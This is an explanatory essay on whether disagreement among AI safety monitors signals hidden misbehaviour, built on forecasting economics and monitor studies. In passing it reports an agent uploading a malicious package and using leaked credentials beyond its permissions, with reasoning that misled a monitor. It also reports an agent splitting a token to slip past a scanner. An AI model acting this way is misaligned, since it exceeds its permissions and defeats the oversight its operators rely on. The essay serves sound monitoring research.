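# Disagreement among AI monitors as a sign of hidden misbehaviour

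## What AI monitors do and what their disagreement could tell us

An AI monitor is an automated system, usually a language model, that reads what another AI model has done and reports how suspicious it looks. Developers use monitors because AI agents now run commands, write code and use websites for hours at a time, and nobody has time to read everything they do. An operator can also have several monitors review the same case. They sometimes disagree, which may mean the case is uncertain, while agreement may mean the conclusion is safe. Economists have argued for decades about whether disagreement among surveyed forecasters indicates uncertainty. The evidence for AI is newer, and most of it concerns judges, which are language models that grade outputs for quality or correctness, rather than monitors that look for misbehaviour.

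### What counts as misbehaviour

Misbehaviour is conduct that a model's developer or user did not authorise and would have stopped if they had seen it. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed a case in which Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. During the exercise, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

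The model did all this to complete its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no other goal. Researchers who build test sets often define misbehaviour differently. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of how weaker models can monitor stronger ones, defines it as pursuing a malicious side task in addition to the task the user authorised. The PyPI upload might not qualify under that definition. Two monitors instructed with different definitions of misbehaviour can therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

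### What a monitor reads and returns

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model together with a prompt, so one model with two prompts makes two monitors. The study's monitors read the user's requests, the agent's tool calls (the commands and searches it issues) and the results. Each writes an assessment ending with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers chose a scale over a yes-or-no answer because it worked significantly better when few false alarms could be tolerated. They recorded a 5 when a monitor refused or gave no valid score, so the scores don't distinguish a refusal from an uncertain assessment.

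The simplest approach is to treat a monitor's suspicion score as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a case is misbehaviour. But if the monitor is a language model, the share of misbehaviour among cases it scores 0.7 may not be 70%.

Many monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This can help or hurt detection. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the PyPI transcript afterwards, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. With the reasoning removed, the flag rate rose to about 50%. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not noticed the harm and said so in its reasoning. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a comparison of five models under five monitoring strategies, likewise found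 that an agent's reasoning can mislead judges on tasks where the agent games its objective, and that no strategy was best for every model.

Some monitors don't read text. An activation probe, for example, is a small classifier that takes in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes text-based monitors as standard for frontier models but notes that they can add considerable delay and cost. A probe costs less to run because it reuses computation the watched model already performs.

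Monitors also differ in how much of a case they see at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reach other systems' private solutions but failed when a scanner detected an authentication token. The agent then split the token in two and reassembled it at run time, so the scanner never saw it whole. Each step could pass when checked on its own. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the entire sequence of actions.

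### From a score to an alarm

A monitor raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. In *Back to Basics*, the operator runs the monitor on harmless cases, sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, exceed it, and sends any new case above it to a human. Other systems act immediately. The classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and lets the user resume it if the alarm was mistaken.

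A false alarm is a harmless case that scores above the threshold, and a miss is a case of misbehaviour that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are misbehaviour. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of the bad cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million cases, it will flag 90 bad ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real.

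*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a monitor can be good at telling bad attempts from harmless ones overall and still perform poorly as an alarm. In one experiment, a probe read the activations of an agent that had just received a tool result containing planted malicious instructions, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The probe scored a randomly chosen bad attempt above a randomly chosen harmless one 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a bad attempt. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and its false alarms are independent, checking one harmless task ten times has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of raising at least one alarm.

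Thresholds can also become outdated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates to the watched model can shift a fixed threshold's false-alarm rate, even though the probe ranks cases about as well as before. In a panel, one outdated threshold is enough to produce split votes unrelated to the case being judged.

### Why the truth is seldom known

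All these rates can be calculated only if someone knows which cases were misbehaviour. Usually nobody does, partly because serious misbehaviour is rare. After its first disclosures, Anthropic ran an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew of and nothing else as severe. An earlier, narrower search had found only three because it missed a set of transcripts with internet access.

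A short list of confirmed cases is also hard to interpret because it can have different causes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write that examples might be scarce because developers have trained the behaviour away, or because the model misbehaves only rarely or only when it expects to escape notice.

Verification is slow even when the transcript is available. In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had judged the behaviour misaligned, after re-running models from points inside the transcripts, questioning them and examining their activations. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use.

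False alarms are easier to measure than misses because harmless cases are plentiful. Gao calculates that at least 59 independent harmless cases are needed to certify, with 95% confidence, that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%. Measuring the miss rate requires confirmed cases of misbehaviour.

### Measuring disagreement

Suppose five monitors read the same transcript and give it suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and each raises an alarm above 0.5. There are several common ways to measure how much they disagree.

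| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vote split | Three scores below the threshold, two above | 3 to 2 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean, 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Interquartile range | Width of the middle half of the scores, 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Entropy of the votes | −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) | 0.97 bits |

Entropy is zero when every vote is the same and highest when the votes divide evenly, at 1 bit for two options. Like the vote split, it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the split becomes 4 to 1 and the entropy 0.72. With a threshold of 0.9, the panel is unanimous, although no monitor has changed its score. The standard deviation and the interquartile range don't depend on the threshold, but they respond differently to an outlier. If the highest score goes from 0.8 to 1.0, the standard deviation rises to 0.33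 and the interquartile range stays the same. The operator's choice of measure can therefore decide whether a panel counts as divided, and the measures differ most when only one monitor gives a high suspicion score.

### The appeal of a signal that needs no labels

None of these calculations requires knowing whether the transcript contained misbehaviour, which is a large advantage when confirmed cases are scarce. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary benchmark questions by measuring the probability that a second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer. Low probability identified wrong answers better than measures of the first model's own uncertainty did. However, the questions tested reasoning, retrieval and mathematics, and no model was trying to conceal anything. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, builds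 the same idea into a design for overseeing legal compliance, in which a case goes to a human if the spread among judges exceeds a set level. Dussert leaves testing that rule to future work.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that if two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, and we can know this without knowing the answer. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because both could have given the same wrong answer.

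Treating agreement as evidence also requires assuming that the monitors are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once we know whether the transcript contains misbehaviour. For example, if a transcript does contain misbehaviour, learning that one monitor missed it doesn't change the chance that another missed it. The definition takes into account whether there was misbehaviour because good monitors will often agree simply by being right.

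The raw agreement rate between two monitors doesn't measure how often they are wrong together. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether misbehaviour had occurred, and their verdicts matched 90.5% of the time. Two judges that were each right on 95% of cases, with unrelated errors, would agree at that rate (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905) and would both be wrong on 0.25% of cases. But two judges that were both wrong on 10% of cases, and each wrong alone on a further 4.75%, would also agree 90.5% of the time, despite making forty times as many shared errors. Distinguishing between these two pairs would require cases with trusted labels.

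Choosing monitors from different companies may not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, explain that judges can share training data, training methods, evaluation templates and blind spots. The frontier judges they tested shared errors across companies about as much as within one. Monitors of a single agent also read the same transcript. If the agent's reasoning in that transcript is misleading, every monitor that reads it is exposed to the same error, regardless of which company built the monitor.

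The PyPI case suggests that differences in input and instructions can matter more than which company made the monitor. Anthropic's monitor flagged 1% of actions when it was shown the reasoning and 50% when it wasn't. Anthropic also tested its own classifier that checks each proposed action against a set of rules, and it would have denied 66%. Part of the gap isn't error, because the classifier applies a somewhat different test, but an operator who had compared the results would have had good reason to read the transcript.

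### A hard case or a mistaken panel

Disagreement among monitors might show whether a particular case is hard to judge, or whether the panel as a whole is likely to be wrong. People easily confuse these two questions.

Early evidence that disagreement among models marks the harder cases is fairly encouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs also each labelled by 100 people. The models' majority answer matched the human majority 90.9% of the time when the models were unanimous and 63.1% of the time when they split.

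About 29 of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have produced fewer than one such error. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges may agree because they recognise quality or because they share blind spots, and that agreement statistics come out the same either way. In that study, models rated the language of answers written in Indian languages. Their scores correlated with one another as closely as human raters' scores did (0.36 in both cases), but with the human scores at only 0.21. A monitoring panel can fail in the same way. If every monitor passes a case of misbehaviour with the same low score, the measured disagreement is zero, as it would be for a harmless case on which they are all correct.

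## What disagreement measures and what it leaves out

The economics paper *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) divides each forecaster's error into a part that all forecasters share and a part specific to that forecaster. Disagreement measures only the specific parts, so a unanimous panel can still be badly wrong if the shared error is large. Most of the derivation also applies to AI monitors.

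### The shared and individual parts of an error

Suppose n forecasters predict next year's inflation. Call the actual figure A and forecaster i's prediction Fᵢ. Each prediction equals the actual figure plus an error, which has two parts:

Fᵢ = A + s + uᵢ

The shared part, s, is the same for every forecaster. If an unforeseen oil shock pushes prices up, every forecast will be too low. The individual part, uᵢ, comes from each forecaster's own model, data and judgement.

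The average prediction is F̄ = A + s + ū, where ū is the average of the individual parts. Subtracting it from each prediction leaves

Fᵢ − F̄ = uᵢ − ū

Subtraction removes both A and s without needing any assumptions. Disagreement, D, is the average of the squares of these differences, so it depends only on the individual errors.

The link to uncertainty does need some. Uncertainty here means the expected squared error of a forecaster chosen at random. Suppose that s and the uᵢ each average zero over many occasions, and that the individual parts are unrelated to s and to one another. Forecaster i's expected squared error is then Var(s) + Var(uᵢ), where Var stands for variance. The expected value of D is (1 − 1/n) times the average of the Var(uᵢ), and in a large panel that factor is close to 1. Putting these together gives Lahiri and Sheng's result:

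uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shared part

The forecasters don't have to be equally accurate. In a panel of five, D will on average be 80% of the average individual variance. Dividing the sum of squared differences by four instead of five corrects this.

A related equation holds on every occasion, whatever the errors. In *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) write that the average squared error equals the squared error of the average forecast plus disagreement. Take three inflation forecasts of 2%, 3% and 4%. Their average is 3% and their disagreement is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If inflation turns out to be 3%, the average forecast is exactly right and the average squared error is 0.67. If inflation turns out to be 6%, disagreement is still 0.67, but the average forecast's squared error is 9, so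 the average squared error is 9.67.

### Lasting biases

The derivation assumed that errors average out over time, but some forecasters are consistently pessimistic. *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2014) followed 17 regular respondents to a Bank of England survey through 27 quarterly rounds. It ranked the respondents in each round and scored the stability of the ranking from 0 (a random order) to 1 (the same order every time). The scores were 0.33 to 0.49 for growth forecasts and 0.15 to 0.27 for inflation forecasts, so respondents who were more optimistic than others in one round tended to be so in other rounds.

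If forecaster i has a lasting bias bᵢ, uncertainty gains a third term, the average of the bᵢ². This term also has two parts. One is the variance of the biases across forecasters, which adds to disagreement on every occasion, including easy ones. The other is the square of the average bias, which comparing forecasters cannot reveal. Lahiri and colleagues assume that biases fade as forecasters learn, and find them tiny in their American data.

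For monitors, biases may matter more. Suppose one monitor in five always scores 0.3 higher than the others would. That alone adds 0.0144 to the variance of the scores on every transcript, whatever the transcript contains. An operator can remove this gap without knowing which transcripts contain misbehaviour, by running all five monitors on the same transcripts and subtracting each monitor's average from its scores. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a mathematical study of panels of AI judges, notes that adjusting scores across a whole dataset doesn't remove a judge's bias on one particular prompt. For instance, a monitor might be harsh only on tasks that use the network. Subtracting averages also won't show whether all five monitors are too lenient by the same amount.

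### Pooling forecasts that state their own uncertainty

A point forecast is a single number, but some surveys also collect density forecasts, in which each forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. The variance of each forecaster's distribution is a measure of their stated uncertainty, which can be compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposed treating the average of several density forecasts as a mixture distribution, which is what results from picking a forecaster at random and then drawing a value from that forecaster's distribution. The variance of a mixture follows a standard formula:

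variance of the pooled forecast = average individual variance + disagreement

Disagreement here is the variance of the forecasters' means. For example, if one forecaster expects inflation of 2% and another 4%, each with a variance of 1, the pooled forecast has a mean of 3% and a variance of 2, which is the average individual variance of 1 plus disagreement of 1. As Boero and colleagues stress, the equation holds for variances, not standard deviations. The pooled standard deviation is 1.41, while adding the two components' standard deviations would give 2.

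Wallis's formula differs from Lahiri and Sheng's similar equation in what it adds disagreement to. It describes what forecasters state, and holds even if all of them are badly wrong, while Lahiri and Sheng's equation describes the errors they actually make. If forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly, their stated variances already include their individual errors, and pooling counts those errors again.

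Knüppel and Krüger (2021) show in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* that when the individual variances are right on average, the variance of the pooled forecast exceeds the expected squared error of the average forecast by twice the expected disagreement. In one of their examples, the outcome is the sum of three unrelated quantities, each normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. One forecaster sees only the first quantity and another sees only the second. Each correctly states a variance of 2, for the two quantities they can't see. Averaging their forecasts uses some of what both know, which reduces the expected squared error to 1.5. But pooling adds the expected disagreement of 0.5 to the stated variance of 2, so the pooled forecast has an expected variance of 2.5, which is too large by 1.

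In terms of the shared variance and expected disagreement, the different measures of uncertainty for a large panel come out as follows.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected squared error of a randomly chosen member | Var(s) + D |
| Expected squared error of the panel's average | Var(s) |
| Variance of the pooled forecast, if members state their uncertainty correctly | Var(s) + 2D |

Economists disagree about which of these a decision-maker should use. Lahiri and colleagues argue for the uncertainty of a typical forecaster, partly because disagreement among experts may itself be a sign that the combined forecast is less certain. Knüppel and Krüger would leave disagreement out of the pooled variance when individual variances are sound, but accept that including it can help when forecasters are overconfident. For an operator who acts on a panel's average score, the error of that average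 matters most, and disagreement adds nothing to it in a large panel.

In Knüppel and Krüger's example, disagreement also doesn't help predict when the average will be wrong. Disagreement depends on the difference between the two visible quantities, which is statistically independent of their sum and of the unseen third quantity, the two things that determine the error of the average. Disagreement is a useful sign only if the shared variance rises and falls with the individual variances, as it might if hard cases caused more shared error and more individual error. The algebra can't be used to determine whether this happens, and the evidence from surveys of forecasters is mixed. Kohli found that split panels of AI judges were wrong more often, which suggests that shared and individual variances do sometimes rise and fall together.

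### The same identity for yes-or-no cases

A monitor judges whether a transcript contains misbehaviour, which has only two possible answers. Code misbehaviour as 1 and harmless behaviour as 0. If a monitor's suspicion score pᵢ is its probability of misbehaviour, its stated variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). That is largest at 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at certainty in either direction. With p as the mean score, the pooling formula becomes:

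p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The equation holds because the first term on the right is p minus the average of the pᵢ², and the second is the average of the pᵢ² minus p². Adding them cancels the average of the pᵢ² and leaves p − p².

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses this equation to separate two sources of uncertainty in a classifier's prediction. It calls the first term aleatoric, meaning randomness in the outcome that more knowledge wouldn't remove, and the second epistemic, meaning ignorance about the right probability. In its image experiments, the pᵢ came from five neural networks trained on the same data. These names fit monitors poorly, because whether a transcript contains misbehaviour is already settled rather than random, and a monitor that gives a score of 0.5 may just have missed the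 relevant line. It is safer to read the first term as the uncertainty expressed in the monitors' individual scores and the second as how much those scores differ.

In one panel of five monitors, four give a score of 0.1 and the fifth gives 0.9. In another panel of five, all the monitors give 0.26.

| | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | Five scores of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Pooled variance (0.26 × 0.74) | 0.1924 | 0.1924 |
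| Average stated variance | 0.0900 | 0.1924 |
| Disagreement | 0.1024 | 0 |
| Squared error of the mean if harmless | 0.0676 | 0.0676 |
| Squared error of the mean if misbehaviour | 0.5476 | 0.5476 |

These cases have the same mean score and therefore the same pooled variance, which is a function of the mean when the question is yes-or-no. Disagreement distinguishes them. In the panel with one high score, all five monitors are fairly confident and at least one is badly wrong. An operator can look up what the dissenter flagged. The panel with five equal scores has no dissenter, and more evidence would probably help more than another reading of the same transcript.

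Disagreement doesn't show which panel has the worse average, though. In the last two rows, the two panels' means have the same error as each other, whether or not the transcript is harmless. Stated uncertainty and disagreement can also both be low when the monitors are badly wrong. If all five monitors give 0.01 to a transcript that contains misbehaviour, the pooled variance is 0.0099 and disagreement is zero, but the squared error is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

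### High disagreement with a sound average, and the reverse

Afrin and Shihab give the corresponding formulas for a panel of J judges. They assume that each judge's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, that all these parts are independent, and that the individual parts have the same variance:

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(individual)

error variance of the mean = Var(shared) + Var(individual)/J

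Errors specific to one monitor add nearly their full variance to disagreement, but averaging reduces their effect on the mean. Errors that all the monitors share carry over fully into the mean and don't affect disagreement. Two invented panels of five monitors show how much disagreement and the error in the mean can differ.

| | Noisy panel | Like-minded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared part | 0.001 | 0.060 |
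| Variance of each individual part | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| Error variance of the mean | 0.011 | 0.061 |

The noisy panel disagrees ten times as much as the other panel, but the error variance of its mean is less than a fifth as large. An operator who kept the panel with less disagreement would therefore keep the less accurate one.

Even an unlimited number of monitors would reduce the error variance of the like-minded panel's mean only from 0.061 to 0.060. The usual margin of error is also misleading here. If the five scores are treated as independent measurements, the estimated variance of their mean is the expected disagreement divided by J − 1, or 0.004/4 = 0.001. That gives a standard error of about 0.03, when the true figure is about 0.25.

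The two-part model doesn't account for errors that only some judges share. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a group of judges, the average correlation between judges' errors can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Such an error would cause disagreement between the group and the other judges, but if the group is a majority of the panel, the dissenters are right.

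### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that no analysis of the scores, even across thousands of transcripts, can recover the shared part without outside information or further assumptions.

1. Write each judge's score on a case as the true value plus that judge's error, leaving aside any fixed bias.
2. Choose any set of shifts, one for each case, that average zero over all cases.
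3. Add each case's shift to its true value, and subtract the same shift from every judge's error on that case.
4. Each score is still the true value plus the error. The shift appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so no score has changed.
5. Disagreement hasn't changed either, nor has any other statistic calculated from the scores. But the shared error has changed by the full amount of the shift.

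The original and shifted versions produce identical scores, so no analysis of the scores can show which one is real. The shifts must average zero so that the errors still average zero, which keeps the shifted version consistent with the model's assumptions.

Suppose five monitors each give transcript A a score of 0.9 and transcript B 0.1, and we know that exactly one of the two contains misbehaviour.

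| | Each monitor's error on A | Each monitor's error on B |
|---|---|---|
| A is misbehaviour, B is harmless | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| A is harmless, B is misbehaviour | +0.9 | −0.9 |

The errors average zero in both rows, and the base rate is the same. Almost anyone would bet on the first row, and with decent monitors they'd be right to. But they would bet that way because these monitors have done well before on cases where somebody knew the answer, and the scores don't contain that information.

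Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they assess tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. Their usual method, latent class analysis, estimates each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. Three tests can give eight combinations of positive and negative results, and the frequencies of these combinations provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are how common the disease is, how often each test catches it, and how often each test correctly clears a healthy patient. The method can therefore estimate all seven, as long as the tests do better than chance and their errors are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it.

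Tests that rely on the same biological principle break the independence condition. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that allowing for the dependence adds too many unknowns for the data to give a unique answer. More tests don't help if any pattern of shared errors is possible, because the number of unknowns is then always more than twice the number of independent frequencies. Ignoring the dependence gives an answer that may be biased. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that analysts ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide beforehand which are dependent. An operator could do something similar with monitors by recording which share a base model, a prompt or a view of the transcript.

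When monitors disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this to list every combination of accuracies that is logically possible given a panel's answers. For example, if one monitor flags 30 of 100 transcripts and another flags 10, they must disagree on at least 20. One of them is wrong on each of those, so at least one monitor has made ten or more mistakes.

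Scores can also be a good guide in practice. If split panels have been wrong more often on labelled cases, it is reasonable to expect the same on new cases, provided they are similar. The labels supply the outside information. The expectation is weakest where panel members make the same mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) examined questions on which at least 80% of AI judges chose the same answer, and found that existing methods struggled to separate wrong verdicts from right ones. The paper's own method did better, even when the questions being compared had identical votes. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the researchers needed correct answers to find out that the method worked.

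### Where the comparison with forecasters strains

Forecasters' shared error comes largely from events that happen after they make their forecasts. Lahiri and colleagues define it as the combined effect of all the shocks between the date of the forecast and the date it concerns, and even perfect forecasters would make it. Monitors judge something that has already happened, so their shared errors have other causes. Sometimes none of them sees the evidence, as when an agent splits a secret token across two steps and every monitor checks one step at a time. At other times they all have the evidence and misread it in the same way.

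An operator can give monitors a longer transcript or records from outside it, whereas nobody can give a forecaster next year's data. But if monitors misread the same evidence in the same way, the operator needs a different kind of monitor instead. There is some evidence that AI judges often share mistakes of this sort. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for a group of smaller models, the average error correlation among leading judges barely changed on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. So questions that were hard for everyone don't fully explain the judges' shared errors, although the experiment doesn't identify what the judges had in common.

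In other ways, monitors are worse off than forecasters. Shocks to the economy push inflation both up and down, so it is reasonable to assume that forecasters' shared errors average out over the years. But a blind spot that monitors share leads to the same mistake each time that kind of case comes up, so it behaves more like a lasting bias of the whole panel. Economists can also compare decades of forecasts with published figures and estimate the shared variance directly. Operators have no such history, because most transcripts never get an authoritative verdict.

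The mathematics also fits monitors less well, because their errors depend on the truth. The truth is 0 or 1 and scores stay between them, so a monitor's error can't be negative on a harmless case or positive on a case of misbehaviour. A single shared variance for all cases can therefore hide how the panel does on misbehaviour, which is what an operator most needs to know. If one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour and every monitor gives all such transcripts 0.01, these misses add only about 0.0001 to the panel's average squared error, so a panel that misses every case could still look excellent. It makes more sense to measure shared error separately on confirmed cases of misbehaviour, though these are scarce.

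Whether an error counts as shared depends on which monitors are on the panel. In the PyPI case, a panel in which every monitor read the model's misleading reasoning could have been nearly unanimous. Adding one monitor that didn't read it would have turned much of the shared error into disagreement, without making any of the original monitors more accurate. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading judge and a smaller open-weight one. But the smaller judges were wrong much more often, so much of the disagreement they add would come from their own mistakes.

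## Testing the idea on economic forecasters

Surveys of professional forecasters are a good place to test whether disagreement indicates uncertainty, because the same people give both point forecasts and density forecasts. Researchers can compare disagreement with stated uncertainty in every survey round, much as an operator could compare the two on every transcript. Once the outcome is known, they can also measure how large the errors were.

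Most of the evidence comes from three quarterly surveys. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) describes two of them. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968 and has had about 40 panellists a quarter since the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. The European Central Bank (ECB) began a similar survey for the euro area in 1999, and just under 60 forecasters answer on average. The Bank of England's survey, which started in 1996, usually gets a little over 20 responses. The correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty in these surveys has ranged from about −0.5 to 0.8, depending on the years and the measures.

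### How researchers measure stated uncertainty

The organisers give forecasters a list of ranges and ask how likely inflation or growth is to fall in each. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that inflation will be between 1.5% and 2%, and a 70% chance that it will be between 2% and 2.5%. If we place each probability at the middle of its range, the forecast has a mean of 2.1% and a variance of 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15² = 0.0525, so its standard deviation is 0.23 percentage points. If we spread each probability evenly across its range instead, the standard deviation is 0.27 percentage points.

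Many researchers fit a smooth curve to the answers, usually a normal distribution, but that doesn't work for this forecaster. Boero and colleagues use the same example to show that the normal curve fits better the narrower it gets, so the best fit has a variance of zero. The software used in several earlier studies returned a small positive variance instead, and its size depended only on when the program stopped searching.

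Some researchers measure the whole panel's uncertainty by averaging the individual variances or taking the median width. Others subtract disagreement from the variance of the pooled forecast, which leaves the average individual variance under Wallis's formula. Most researchers measure disagreement by the standard deviation or the interquartile range of the point forecasts.

### Four decades of American data

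In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) made the first comparison, using the US survey from late 1968 to mid-1981, and found a modest positive link. In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, Giordani and Söderlind (2003) extended the period and fitted normal curves to the individual answers. They found a link that was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

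Rich and Tracy (2010), in *The Relationships Among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty*, reached the opposite conclusion using US data from 1968 to the early 2000s. They measured uncertainty with Wallis's formula and with entropy, and found little evidence that disagreement was a useful substitute for either. Rich, Song and Tracy (2012), in *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, repeated the objections that Giordani and Söderlind used normal curves, which fit many of the individual answers poorly, and calculated disagreement from the means of the density forecasts when they could have used the point forecasts. If disagreement and uncertainty are both calculated from the same densities, a mistake in reading a density can raise or lower both at once and make them look related.

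The choice of years probably affects the result as much as the method does. Boero and colleagues point out that inflation was high and volatile for most of the period Zarnowitz and Lambros studied. Later studies added two decades in which US inflation and output were much steadier, and the link weakened.

Lahiri and Sheng (2010) expected the opposite pattern, because their equation implies that disagreement should be a better guide to uncertainty when shared shocks are small. They split the US data in the mid-1980s and ran a regression linking disagreement and uncertainty. The slope for inflation was 0.43 in 1969–1983 and 0.76 in 1984–2007, and the slope for output in the later period was 0.72. A slope of 1 would mean that disagreement and uncertainty change by equal amounts, so disagreement does look like a better guide in the calmer decades.

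This result calls for caution for two reasons. The US survey asks about fixed calendar years, so forecasters look less far ahead as the year goes on. Uncertainty and disagreement both shrink as the target date approaches, and the R-squared that Lahiri and Sheng report (the share of variation their regression explains) includes this effect. A good fit therefore doesn't show that disagreement tracks uncertainty from one year to the next. Disagreement was also much smaller than uncertainty, at 0.37 against 1.25 for output four quarters ahead.

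### British and European results

In an earlier article, Boero and colleagues found only a weak link in the Bank of England's survey for 1996–2005. These were quiet years, in which the inflation measure that the Bank then targeted stayed between 1.9% and 3.2%. They later studied the surveys from May 2006 to November 2012, which include the financial crisis, and found correlations from 0.54 to 0.81.

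Clements and colleagues note that observations from the onset of the crisis largely account for the high correlations. In the first two years of the new data, disagreement was low and neither measure moved much. Both then rose quickly when the crisis began, and disagreement rose proportionately more.

Rich and colleagues studied the ECB's survey from 1999 to 2011, in work later published as Abel and colleagues (2016). They compared disagreement with uncertainty for inflation and growth, both for the next year and for the year after that, using two methods. One subtracted disagreement from the pooled variance, and the other used interquartile ranges. Over the whole period, all eight correlations were positive, but disagreement explained at most about 20% of the variation in uncertainty and usually 10% or less. When they used only the data up to mid-2007, before the crisis, six of the eight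 were negative.

The table sets the British correlations beside the European ones from the subtraction method.

| Forecast | Bank of England, 2006–2012 | ECB, 1999 to mid-2007 | ECB, 1999–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, first year ahead | 0.77 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| Inflation, second year ahead | 0.76 | −0.37 | 0.29 |
| Growth, first year ahead | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Growth, second year ahead | 0.67 | −0.06 | 0.28 |

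Subtraction could create negative correlations by itself, because a measurement error that makes disagreement look too large makes uncertainty look too small when disagreement is subtracted. But the method based on interquartile ranges involves no subtraction, and its pre-crisis correlations for inflation were even more negative, at −0.51 and −0.53. In quiet years, European forecasters seem to have stated slightly more uncertainty about inflation when they agreed more.

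The crisis didn't produce correlations as high in the European data as in the British data because disagreement and stated uncertainty about inflation rose together but then diverged. Disagreement spiked during the recession and then returned to roughly its earlier range, while stated uncertainty rose steadily from 2007 and was still rising at the end of the sample.

In *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, Glas (2020) extended the European data to the end of 2018 and concluded that disagreement was generally a poor proxy for uncertainty. The strength of the link depended on the variable, the horizon, the measure of spread, and whether disagreement was measured from the point forecasts or the means of the densities. The type of curve fitted to the densities mattered much less. Glas also found that the link was weaker within the periods before and after the recession began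 than in the two combined. That would happen if much of the overall correlation came from both measures shifting upward once around 2008, while their smaller movements before and after the shift had little connection.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement and uncertainty respond to different things. Glas and Hartmann (2016), in *Inflation uncertainty, disagreement and monetary policy*, found that forecasters in the ECB survey reported more uncertainty about inflation when monetary policy was expansionary and disagreed more when it was contractionary. Glas found that reported uncertainty was associated with uncertainty about economic policy in general, while disagreement was associated with the fluctuations investors expected in financial markets.

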